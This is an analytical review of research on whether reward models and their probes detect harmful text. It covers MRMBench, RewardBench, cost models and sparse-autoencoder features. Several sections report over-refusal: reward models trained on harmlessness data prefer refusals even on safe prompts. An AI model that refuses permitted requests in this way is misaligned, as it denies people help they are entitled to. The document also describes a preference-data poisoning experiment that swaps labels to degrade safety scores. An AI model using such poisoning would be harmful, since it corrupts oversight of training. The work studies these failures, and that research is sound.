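RM-Mistral-7B scores 67.3% with two classes and 79.3% with three, although three should be harder. Treating two of a three-class probe's answers as the same turns it into a two-class probe. This corrects any wrong answer where the probe confused those two classes, and it can't make a right answer wrong. So if both versions use the same test responses, a probe on RM-Mistral's hidden states can score at least 79.3% on Easy, and the 67.3% is another sign of a poorly trained probe.

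The general Mistral model has the same anomaly, scoring 68.6% on Easy and 72.0% on Hard. The Hard scores are therefore the better comparison, and there the reward model leads by 7.3 points with a margin of 3.7, in line with the Llama results. But preference training doesn't always help. Another reward model with Mistral-7B in its name, RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA-v1, scores 72.2% on Hard, practically the same as the general model.

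### What the baselines are

The five main baselines in Wang and colleagues' study were probably not trained as reward models. They carry the names of ordinary released models, and the captions in the extended version describe them as "not trained on preference data". Wang and colleagues also contrast one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GPM to show what preference training adds. However, they also write that the baselines "have been trained as reward models". If that were true, the table would compare reward models with other reward models and couldn't answer the question.

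The captions need a qualification because Meta used human preferences to turn its Llama models into chatbots. The Llama baselines have therefore had some preference training, though not as reward models, so the Llama rows measure what reward training adds to a chat model. Gemma-2-2B is different because that name refers to the purely pretrained version.

The backbone is known for certain in only some of the pairs. Wang and colleagues state that GPM started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model card *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1* lists Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base. The names of QRM and GRM indicate the Llama generation, but not whether training started from the general model or from another reward model. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which scores 87.5% on Easy, started from one of Skywork's reward models, so its lead over the general model reflects two rounds of training.

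The Gemma reward models were probably built from a different generation of Gemma than the baseline. The baseline, Gemma-2-2B, is a second-generation model with 26 layers, while the first-generation Gemma 2B has 18. When Wang and colleagues probe several layers of GPM-Gemma-2B, another reward model in their table, its top layer is layer 18. RM-Gemma-2B's name also fits the first generation. GPM-Gemma-2B's 5.3-point lead over the baseline could therefore come from the backbone, the reward training or both. Christian and colleagues found that differences between backbones can survive identical preference training.

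It is also uncertain which training objective the best result, GPM's 90.9%, supports. Wang and colleagues mark GPM as a standard classifier with a reward head, but a leaderboard table that Skywork reproduces lists it as a "custom classifier", so the result may be weak evidence about the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

### Had the reward models seen this kind of data before?

A reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF has an advantage when researchers probe it for that dataset's harm labels. FsfairX may have this advantage. According to its model card, its licence derives from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a release of the same dataset, which suggests that the developers trained on it.

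To guard against this, Wang and colleagues drew their test data from the original validation split, which developers usually leave out of training. They also avoided reward models known to have trained on similar datasets, though FsfairX seems to be an exception. Using a separate split keeps a model from memorising the test responses, but the model can still learn how PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators define harm.

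A smaller experiment in the appendix suggests that the results depend on how harm is defined. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel PKU-SafeRLHF responses as fair or unfair, and as ethical or unethical, then trained new probes on eight reward models. GPM, which has the highest harmlessness score, came fourth on fairness with 80.5% and seventh on ethics with 72.7%. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B led both, with 82.3% and 76.3%. Some of these gaps are within sampling error, and the experiment included no general model, but GPM's large lead on harm seems specific to the original labels. MRMBench has no transfer test, so it is unclear whether any reward model's advantage would hold on a new dataset or under a different harm policy.

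### Only the last layer

MRMBench probes only the last layer. To justify this, Wang and colleagues compared layers 4, 12, 24 and 32 of GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, and layers 4, 8, 14 and 18 of GPM-Gemma-2B, and found that the last layer did best in both models. But both are reward models, and a general model's best layer for detecting harm may be a middle one.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains the same linear probe on pretrained models and on preference-tuned versions of them. For the small model Qwen 3 0.6B, with preference labels from the Nectar dataset, accuracy was highest around layer 15 of 28, so comparing only the last layers would have missed the peak.

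The Llama and Mistral leads are probably real for briefly trained probes on the last layer, using PKU-SafeRLHF's labels. They could shrink if each general model were probed at its best layer, and no published result rules that out.

### Do better probe scores mean better reward models?

Wang and colleagues also checked whether probe accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models, using five amounts of preference data (from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons) on each of two backbones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then used each reward model to train the same chat model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes high-scoring responses more likely. To measure harmlessness, they had GPT-4 compare the chat model's answers to XSTest prompts before and after PPO.

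The correlation between win rates and probe accuracy on Hard was above 0.8 for each of the six preferences. On overall quality, the correlation was 0.89 for MRMBench, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, two benchmarks that test whether a reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The ten reward models differ mainly in size and amount of training data, and either could improve both the probe score and the chat model without one causing the other. The harmlessness judge also assesses only which answer is less harmful, so a chat model that refused even XSTest's safe prompts could win that comparison.

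The ten models would be more valuable for testing whether harm becomes easier to detect with a probe as preference training proceeds, because they share a source of preference data and a training recipe and come from two known backbones. The test would need to include the two unmodified backbones as models with zero preference comparisons, but the published plots include only the reward models.

### Distances to centroids

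The second method in the same work needs no trained weights. Wang and colleagues call it inference-time probing, and they use it to estimate which preferences lie behind a particular reward. For each preference, they group validation responses by label and find the centre of each group's hidden states, called a centroid, with a standard clustering algorithm. When a new prompt and response come in with hidden state h, they compute its distance to each centroid c:

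d = ‖h − c‖

which is the ordinary straight-line distance in a space with thousands of dimensions. If h lies close to the harmlessness centroids, they conclude that the reward depends heavily on harmlessness. A request for pipe-bomb instructions, paired with a refusal, gives one such case.

The distance is not enough to support that conclusion. The harmlessness centroids come from PKU-SafeRLHF and the other five sets from HelpSteer, so a question about bombs may be close to the harmlessness centroids simply because PKU-SafeRLHF contains many similar questions. Being close to a centroid also doesn't prove that the reward head uses what the centroid represents.

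The method does have a practical use. During PPO, Wang and colleagues discarded any response whose hidden state was more than 140 units from every centroid, on the theory that the reward model's scores were unreliable for such responses. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the resulting chat model had a win rate of 62.5%, against 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. The appendix gives 63.5% for the same threshold. Four other thresholds also did better than ordinary PPO, with win rates between 59.6% and 62.9%.

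We learn little from this about separating harmful from harmless text. The win rate was 63.5% with two centroids per preference and still 63.0% with one, which averages the harmful and harmless responses together. The benefit seems to come from spotting unfamiliar responses, which doesn't require identifying the harmful ones.

### Related probing experiments

Other studies test parts of the same question, though none repeats the harm comparison between a reward model and its backbone. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* comes closest, because it holds both the backbone and the probe fixed. On Qwen 3 0.6B, probes were more accurate on the preference-tuned version than on the pretrained one at most layers, but the pretrained version already contained much of the information about which response people preferred. Accuracy varied more by dataset than by model family, at about 75–80% on Nectar,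 60–63% on UltraFeedback and 58–62% on HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's annotators agree with one another roughly 63% of the time, so label noise may leave little room for any model to do better on that dataset. The tuned models generate text and have no reward head, and the labels record which response people preferred, not which was harmful.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests whether a probe for harmful requests keeps working after its model changes. The researchers trained probes on base models from four families, then applied them without retraining to two successors of the base models: a reasoning model trained by distillation (imitating another model's outputs) and an instruction-tuned chat model. AUROC stayed about the same, even though the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Two directions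 35 degrees apart are still similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. This supports the view that the backbone supplies most of what a harm probe uses, at least for requests. The same test on a reward model would take little compute. It would apply a probe trained on the backbone to the reward model and compare it with a probe trained on the reward model from scratch.

Reward training can also make preferences harder for a linear probe to read when it moves a model's hidden states further from those of the pretrained model. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares two versions of Llama reward models that learned from a weaker model's judgments. One used plain training, and the other used ANCHOR, a method that keeps the hidden states closer to the pretrained model's. The researchers froze both and trained the same linear probe on human preference labels from HelpSteer3. The probe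 scored 4.12 points higher on HelpSteer3 with the ANCHOR version than with the plain one. In transfer tests, it scored 4.89 points higher on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 0.92 points higher on UltraFeedback. Since the plain version learned from the weak model's mistakes as well as its correct judgments, the result may not apply to reward models trained on human labels.

Some probes avoid the problem of comparing scores across prompts. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) takes the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses at every layer, and trains a probe to identify which of the two was subtracted. Any vector common to both hidden states, such as an offset that depends only on the prompt, cancels out. Applying this method to a reward model and its backbone, using harmlessness comparisons, would test how well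 each represents which of two responses is safer. It couldn't test whether either response is harmful, because the subtraction also removes any harm the two share.

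## Benchmark tests of reward scores as harm detectors

Probes use a reward model's internal activations, but developers normally use only its final score. Most of the evidence about that score comes from benchmarks that test whether the model scores the best of several responses to one prompt highest. The leading reward models now do so on more than 95% of safety prompts. They could still be poor harm detectors, because the benchmarks never compare responses to different prompts, and because a model can often pass just by scoring refusals higher.

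### RewardBench: refusing and answering

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its safety section has 740 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response, and a reward model judges a pair correctly if it scores the better response higher. In 490 pairs, the better response refuses a request that a chatbot should turn down, and the worse one complies. The other 250 pairs use safe prompts from XSTest that look unsafe, and the better response answers them.

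A model that always scored refusals higher would get 66.2% of the pairs right, so pairs where the refusal should score higher and pairs where it shouldn't need separate figures. The table shows three models with very different scoring patterns.

| Model | Refusing is right (490 pairs) | Answering is right (250 pairs) | All 740 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 92.2% | 87.2% | 90.5% |
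| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 86.3% | 41.6% | 71.2% |
| UltraRM-13B | 39.2% | 94.8% | 58.0% |

The first and last columns are averages of the published subset scores, weighted by number of pairs. Lambert and colleagues say they use the same weighting, but their published overall averages (92.2%, 76.3% and 54.3%) don't match it.

Lambert and colleagues scored the chat model Qwen1.5-14B-Chat through its implicit reward. Its score of 71.2% is only five points above what always preferring the refusal would score. UltraRM does far worse than chance on some subsets. It ranks the correct response higher in only 18 of the 100 pairs with dangerous requests, so reversing its scores would get 82 right. Its scores therefore separate the two responses quite well, but in the wrong direction. Lambert and colleagues attribute this pattern to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

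RM-Mistral-7B's two-class probe did unusually poorly on MRMBench, but the model scores 87.1% on RewardBench's safety section, almost level with FsfairX at 87.8%. This is consistent with the probe having been badly trained.

### RewardBench 2: refusing only

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs each prompt with four responses, only one of which is correct, so random guessing scores 25%. Its safety section has 450 prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a chatbot should decline in whole or in part. Each has one response that declines and three that comply. For example, one user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response refuses and mentions infections and scarring.

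This format is harder in general, but its safety section no longer includes pairs in which answering is the right choice. A reward model that always scored refusals highest would therefore get a nearly perfect score on that section. A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons, which may prefer refusal almost every time, would also score very well there but be useless for ordinary questions.

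Most recent chat models correctly decline these requests, so Malik and colleagues took responses from older and deliberately unsafe models, and used system prompts to trick others into complying. A reward model might recognise the style of those responses as well as their content, which could also help it detect them.

In the published table of 21 top models, safety scores run from 88.1% to 96.9%, with a median of 92.2%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores highest, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the benchmark overall, gets 96.7%. General models prompted to act as judges do somewhat worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 88.1% and Claude Opus 4 at 89.5%. This isn't a comparison of hidden states, because a prompted judge has to express its verdict in words and often gives several responses the same rating, and the providers' content filters may have blocked some requests.

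Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss. They varied the backbone and used two collections of preference data, one from Skywork and one built for Tulu, a family of open chat models. These are the safety scores for three of the backbones, each from the run with the best overall result.

| Backbone | Tulu preferences | Skywork preferences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
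| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86.7% | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 78.4% | 83.6% | 79.8% |

Training on Skywork's preferences gives scores 5 to 9 points higher than training on Tulu's for all five backbones of this size. The backbone seems to matter about as much, with gaps of 8 to 10 points when the data are the same, but some of that gap comes from training settings. The Qwen model in the table was trained on the Tulu data for two passes. After one pass it scored 88.0% on safety, almost ten points higher and above every other model in that column. A gap of a few points between two reward models is therefore weak evidence about their data or their backbones. The effect of reward training itself also can't be measured in this experiment, because an unmodified backbone has no reward score to test.

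High accuracy may also drop when the text changes slightly. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests whether reward models remain reliable when their inputs change in realistic ways. It found high risks for nearly all the models it tested on the safety sections of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, with larger and more widespread failures on RewardBench 2.

### From pairs to single responses

A detector must classify each response on its own, which requires a score threshold. Zero does not work as a default because reward models' scores are centred on different values. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten leading reward models the same prompt and the same set of one-token answers, and average scores ranged from −30.4 to +16.6 across the models. Two Skywork models with the same Gemma backbone averaged −30.4 and −9.3. Lambert and colleagues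 likewise found that few reward models had scores centred on zero.

A developer could fix this by choosing a separate threshold for each model from labelled examples. The offset that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free for each prompt is harder to deal with. A simple model gives an idea of how much it could matter. Suppose each prompt has one safe and one harmful response, and the safe one gets a bonus of m. Every score also includes random noise with standard deviation v, and every prompt adds its own offset, with standard deviation u, to both scores. If the noise and the offsets follow bell curves, then

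pair accuracy = Φ( m / √(2v²) )

AUROC = Φ( m / √(2v² + 2u²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The offset is missing from the first formula because it cancels within a pair.

Without offsets, a reward model with 95% pair accuracy would also have an AUROC of 0.95, and a threshold that flags 5% of safe responses would catch 75% of harmful ones. If offsets account for half the variation in scores, the AUROC is 0.82 and a threshold with the same false-positive rate catches only 35%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's range for helpfulness data, where offsets account for 34% to 64% of the variation, would give an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.77. These estimates assume that offsets are unrelated to harm. Detection will be better if dangerous prompts tend to get lower offsets, and worse if they tend to get higher ones.

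Lambert and colleagues released the scores behind their RewardBench results, so researchers could test reward models as harm detectors without new data. They could pool the 1,480 safety responses, label the 490 that comply with bad requests as harmful, and compute one AUROC for each reward model. Running a guard model such as Qwen3Guard on the same responses would allow a direct comparison with the reward models, which pair accuracy can't provide. The pool should also include harmless answers to ordinary requests, since most of RewardBench's harmless responses are refusals.

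### The cost model of Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* deals with the missing threshold during training, through a cost model that learns from harm labels as well as preferences. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the loss, which for one pair is

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

C₁ is the cost of the more harmful response, and C₂ is the cost of the less harmful one. Each s is +1 if its response is unsafe and −1 if it is safe.

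The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the more harmful response in the place of the preferred one. The other two are the sign terms, which fix the zero point. Suppose the instructions for a would-be serial killer get a cost of 2 and the refusal gets −1. The three terms are then 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total loss of 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs doesn't change the first term, but it raises the refusal's cost to 2, which wrongly marks it as unsafe. The refusal's sign term rises to 2.13 and the total loss to 2.18.

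The sign terms also fit into the preference model. Dai and colleagues imagine a response on the border between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a response with cost C is more harmful than this one is σ(C − 0), or σ(C). Each sign term is therefore the loss for an extra comparison between a real response and the imaginary one. On the researchers' own dataset, the costs formed one cluster for safe responses and another for unsafe ones.

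This makes the cost model a preference model built to be a harm classifier, but its difference from an ordinary reward model is easy to lose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also trains a cost model and treats any cost above zero as harmful. It describes the training loss as Bradley–Terry and leaves out additional terms that widen the margins between costs. If the omitted terms include the sign terms, nothing in the training sets the boundary between harmless and harmful at zero.

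*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that the preference term degrades the classifier. When both responses are safe, the loss still trains the model to assign a higher cost to the one that annotators thought less safe. The paper also claims that the preference term outweighs the labels, because k responses to one prompt have only k labels but form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. In one of the paper's examples, a safe response about a jailbreak scene in a book gets a cost of 0.80, which counts as unsafe.

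The example may well show a real error, but the explanation is doubtful. Every pair adds two sign terms to the loss above, so the number of labels grows with the number of pairs. The loss also doesn't need to give a safe response a positive cost. If both responses are safe, then for a given cost of the safer one, the loss is lowest when the other has half that cost, which is still below zero (−1 if the safer one has −2, for example). Noisy labels or poor generalisation to unfamiliar prompts are more likely causes.

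### ENCORE and separate safety rules

A single reward score has to combine many kinds of harm. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model with a separate output head for each safety rule, such as "Prevention of Discrimination". Combining the heads' scores then requires choosing how much weight to give each rule.

For an earlier version of the work, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), they took ten rules and had Llama3-70B-Instruct, a general model, rate responses from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF against each one. For every rule they measured how often the response that humans preferred got the higher rating. They also measured the entropy of the ratings:

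H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of responses with a given rating. Entropy is zero if a rule gives every response the same rating, and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. Across the ten rules, the correlation was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined.

ENCORE therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to

exp(−Hₖ/τ)

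and scales the weights to add up to 1. The constant τ is 2 by default, so a rule whose entropy is one unit lower gets about 1.65 times the weight. Li and colleagues report that this beats equal weights, random weights, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and prompted language-model judges on RewardBench's safety tasks. They add that their model, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms several larger reward models.

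Li and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that a rule whose ratings are spread almost evenly across the possible scores resembles random guessing. They prove that such a rule gets almost no weight when training starts from small weights and uses the Bradley–Terry loss. But low entropy alone can't make a rule accurate. A rule that rated every response 1 would have zero entropy, so the method would give it the largest weight even though it couldn't tell any two responses apart. The method works only because the rules they chose aren't like that, and ten rules are a small sample.

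ENCORE is also more like a guard model than its name suggests. Its heads are trained to predict ratings of single responses on a fixed scale, so their scores don't have the arbitrary offset of Bradley–Terry scores. The ratings come from a general model, so the information about harm was available without reward training.

### What changes a reward model's mind

A reward model can correctly choose between two responses for poor reasons. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) look for those reasons by making small edits to the responses and checking how the scores change. They have GPT-4o rewrite each response along 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and clarity, to make the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better. If an edit reverses the reward model's choice, that attribute probably mattered.

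One study tested three small reward models. Two of them, v1 and v2, have the same architecture and 0.4 billion parameters, but only v2 had been trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons. On that data, v2's choices were most sensitive to edits that affected harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality and whether the response avoided answering. The other two models showed different patterns of sensitivity. The matched architecture makes the comparison between v1 and v2 useful, and the result supports the prediction that harmlessness preferences shape a reward model's response to harm more than general preferences do.

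In one pair, a user asks about someone's phone number. The better response protects the owner's privacy, and the worse one tries to find out more about the owner. Both models score the better response higher, so a benchmark would rate them equally on this pair. But v1's preference flips after various edits to the better response, including ones that make it less assertive or less relevant. Only two edits, to sensitivity and informativeness, flip v2's preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v1 scored the responses on manner and helpfulness and did not detect the privacy problem.

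But v2 has failures of its own. In another pair, a user asks about betting on dog fights, and v2 correctly scores an evasive response above one that engages with the question. Adding detailed advice on spotting a winning dog to the second response raised its score, in one case above that of the evasive response. Making the evasive response disrespectful to the user also raised its score, and Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful edits in two reward models with 8 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues picked these examples because they were typical of v2's sensitivities, but we can't infer from individual cases how often such reversals happen.

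### Low scores for harmless words

In the one-token experiment by Christian, Kirk and colleagues, which used the question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs, profanity and words for violent crimes. But it also gave "blacks" −9.25, next to "killers" at −9.31. A Llama-based model from the same developer gave "homosexuals" −11.31, slightly below "jihadists". Its lowest score went to a fragment of code, ".assertFalse", below words for sexual violence.

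A code fragment is a bad answer to the question, so a low reward is reasonable but doesn't indicate harm. The low scores for identity terms are more worrying. Christian and colleagues suspect that these groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data, and that the models have learned to penalise any mention of them. In a search for the lowest-scoring short answers under the Gemma-based model, "Jews" turned up both when the question asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst. A low score makes sense for calling a group the worst thing ever, but hardly for calling it the greatest. A threshold on such a score would wrongly flag harmless text about these groups, a known fault of hate-speech classifiers.

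They also compared the models with human judgments from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things to rank higher. Of roughly 7,500 items, "Black people" ranked around 200th among humans and 6,591st on average among the models. The site's users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't. Still, the pattern of agreement is discouraging for harm detection. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 for the 100 items that humans ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. Humans ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the reward models ranked it substantially higher.

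## Studies of the internal features of reward models

When a reward model scores a refusal above bomb instructions, it may be responding to the danger of the instructions or just to the refusal. Several studies have searched reward models for the features and neurons behind such scores. They have found many that affect a model's choices on safety prompts, but the clearest results point to refusal at least as much as to harm. None compares a reward model's features with those of its unmodified backbone, a comparison that MRMBench attempts.

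### Sparse autoencoders

A single entry of a hidden state usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes the entries hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates the hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are active for any given text. For a hidden state x, it computes

z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

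where z is the list of features and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each hidden state from a handful of features. This needs no labels, and many of the features turn out to have a recognisable meaning. To find it, researchers (or a language model) read the texts that activate a feature most.

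### Safety features in SAFER

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied this method to reward models trained for safety. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, on about 102,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from three-quarters of the way up the network, using first general web text and then the preference data. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time.

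To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activation over the preferred responses (h⁺) and over the rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features that got a 5. Here are six examples.

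| Feature | What activates it | More active in |
|---|---|---|
| 1472 | Harmful, explicit or discriminatory material | Preferred responses |
| 5351 | Personal data and privacy law | Preferred responses |
| 13679 | Refusing to help with illegal or harmful acts | Preferred responses |
| 8102 | Insults | Rejected responses |
| 12174 | Hacking and data theft | Rejected responses |
| 11702 | Avoiding violence and harm | Rejected responses |

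Two of these features seem to be more active in the wrong kind of response. Feature 1472 has the highest score, 0.59, so it is at least 3.9 times as active in preferred responses as in rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o describes it as content that engages in or promotes harm. This may be because refusals often name the harm involved in the request. The texts that activate feature 11702 are about avoiding harm, but it is more active in rejected responses. In one example, a user asks how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the rejected response refuses because this would not be "a safe or positive activity". Both features may therefore depend more on a response's topic, or on whether it is a refusal, than on whether it is harmful.

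The rating step doesn't distinguish features that respond to unsafe content from features that respond to refusals. GPT-4o's instructions list "unsafe content or refusal" as an example of what to rate 5, so a feature that responds only to apologies would also qualify. GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating to over 80% of 500 randomly chosen features, but the humans used the same instructions.

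### Poisoning and cleaning the preference data

Shi and colleagues tested their features by using them to choose which training examples to corrupt. They scored each response by adding up the activations of the features that favour preferred responses, subtracting those of the features that favour rejected ones, and dividing by the response's length. A preference pair's safety score is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's. They swapped the labels of the pairs with the highest safety scores, trained new reward models on the altered data, and tested them on RewardBench.

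The table shows the results for the 1B model, which scored 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on chat before any swapping.

| How they chose the pairs | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2% | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By difference in reward | 89.9% | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By safety features | 83.1% | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Swapping only about 500 pairs chosen by safety features cut the safety score by 9 points. Chat performance stayed about the same even when ten times as many pairs were swapped, so the features are specific to safety prompts. When pairs were ranked by GPT-4o-mini's scores instead, the safety score barely changed (91.9% with 5% of pairs swapped).

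But this test can't separate harm from refusal either. In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response tends to refuse a dangerous request and the rejected one tends to comply. Swapping the two responses teaches the model to prefer compliance, and refusing is the right choice in two-thirds of RewardBench's safety pairs, so the score would drop whether the features track harm or refusal. Separate results for the pairs where answering is right would help, but Shi and colleagues report only the combined score.

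They also tried removing the lowest-scoring pairs, on the theory that these are mislabelled. Removing 4% of the data worked best, raising the safety score from 92.3% to 94.2% for the 1B model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the 3B model. Both gains are within sampling error for a test of 740 pairs. Most other amounts also gave small gains, but the paper reports two different scores for the 3B model with 8% removed. One table gives 95.95% and another gives 94.83%, which would be no improvement.

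Some of the low-scoring pairs are mislabeled. In one, the preferred response explains how to use someone's personal information without getting caught. But another pair, which scores −3.94, has a reasonable label. The user asks how to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use, and the preferred response helps while the rejected one refuses. Removing such pairs could make a reward model more likely to favor refusing harmless requests.

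A small experiment directly tested how feature 3389, which is active when a response refuses or discourages harm, affects the reward. Multiplying the feature's activation by five raised the preferred response's reward by 1.04 on average in 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The feature clearly affects the reward, but its description covers refusals as well as harm.

Shi and colleagues don't report running the same analysis on Llama 3.2 before reward training, which would be the obvious control. They compare their autoencoder with one trained only on general web text, but both take the reward model's hidden states as input. They also plot features from four models and find separate clusters of safe and unsafe features in each. Three of the models have the names of ordinary Qwen3 models. If those three had no reward training, it can't have produced their clusters, but Shi and colleagues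 don't say whether they had any.

### A reward built from a general model's features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, come closer to a control, although they had a different aim. Their design, SARM, puts the autoencoder inside the reward model. They trained it on the middle layer of general Llama 3 models, using ordinary web text, and then froze it. They discarded all the later layers and defined the reward as a weighted sum of the features:

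r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

where M is the number of features. They then trained the weights, along with the layers below the autoencoder, with the Bradley–Terry loss on Skywork's preference data.

Here are four of the features for which they publish weights.

| Feature | GPT-4o's label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
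| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 |

Feature 17289 is active on text about credit card theft, deleting evidence of a hack, and suicide. Since the autoencoder learned its features from a general model, this suggests that Llama 3 already represents harmful advice halfway through the network, and that reward training mainly has to give it a negative weight. The evidence isn't conclusive because Zhang and colleagues interpreted the features after training had changed the layers below. Researchers could measure how much reward training added by running the frozen autoencoder on both the original and the trained layers and comparing how well feature 17289 separates harmful from harmless responses.

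The labels also fit some of their examples loosely. The examples for "ethical considerations" include an offer to answer any other questions and a suggestion to discuss equality and respect instead, which read like the end of a refusal. One of the "derogatory and offensive" examples is a mild joke about people from three countries in a bar.

On RewardBench 2, the largest SARM model scores 91.3% on safety using half the layers of an 8B model, while Skywork's 8B reward model scores 94.2% using all its layers. Replacing SARM's pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowers its safety score to 88.9%, a drop within sampling error for 450 prompts. Training the autoencoder on all tokens, instead of only those that end a sentence, raises the score slightly to 92.9%. The interpretable features may help people understand the reward, but there is little sign that they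 improve safety judgments.

In a case study, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most strongly associated with preferred responses in RM-Bench's safety data and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, this visibly raised the scores of correct responses to safety prompts, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. But every correct response to those safety prompts declines the request at least in part, so boosting a refusal feature would have the same effect. The other scores also cover both harmful answers and responses to ordinary questions, and harmful answers make up at most about a fifth of them, so a change in the scores of harmful answers could be hard to see.

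### Models that learned to prefer refusal

The clearest evidence about refusal comes from *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026). Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF with the Bradley–Terry loss. The backbones were three sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and three of SmolLM2, a newer family of small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each backbone on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons or both, using three random seeds for each combination. The three types of model therefore share the same backbones and training settings but differ in the amount of training data, because HH-RLHF has far more helpfulness comparisons than harmlessness comparisons.

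The figures below are average accuracies over all six backbones. Chance on RewardBench 2 is 25%.

| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusing is right** | | | |
| XSTest | 98.67% | 11.51% | 86.08% |
| Dangerous requests | 95.78% | 0.22% | 41.56% |
| Offensive requests | 99.00% | 18.67% | 87.00% |
| Do Not Answer | 88.73% | 11.15% | 31.17% |
| RM-Bench | 97.39% | 8.31% | 83.96% |
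| RewardBench 2 | 69.68% | 11.09% | 33.41% |
| **Answering is right** | | | |
| XSTest | 5.76% | 91.36% | 63.91% |
| RM-Bench | 11.56% | 91.72% | 57.84% |

On XSTest, the harmlessness-only models prefer the better response 98.67% of the time when it is a refusal, but only 5.76% of the time when it answers the request. A rule that always preferred the refusal would score 100% and 0%, respectively.

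These models had learned to prefer refusals, which is different from detecting harm. On safe prompts, both responses are harmless, so a score that measured only harmfulness should pick the right one about half the time. The models picked it only 5.76% of the time, which takes a strong preference for refusals. They probably learned this preference because few of HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons penalise an unnecessary refusal. The same models also choose the better response in only 17.8% of AlpacaEval's easy pairs, where one answer to an ordinary request is much better than the other.

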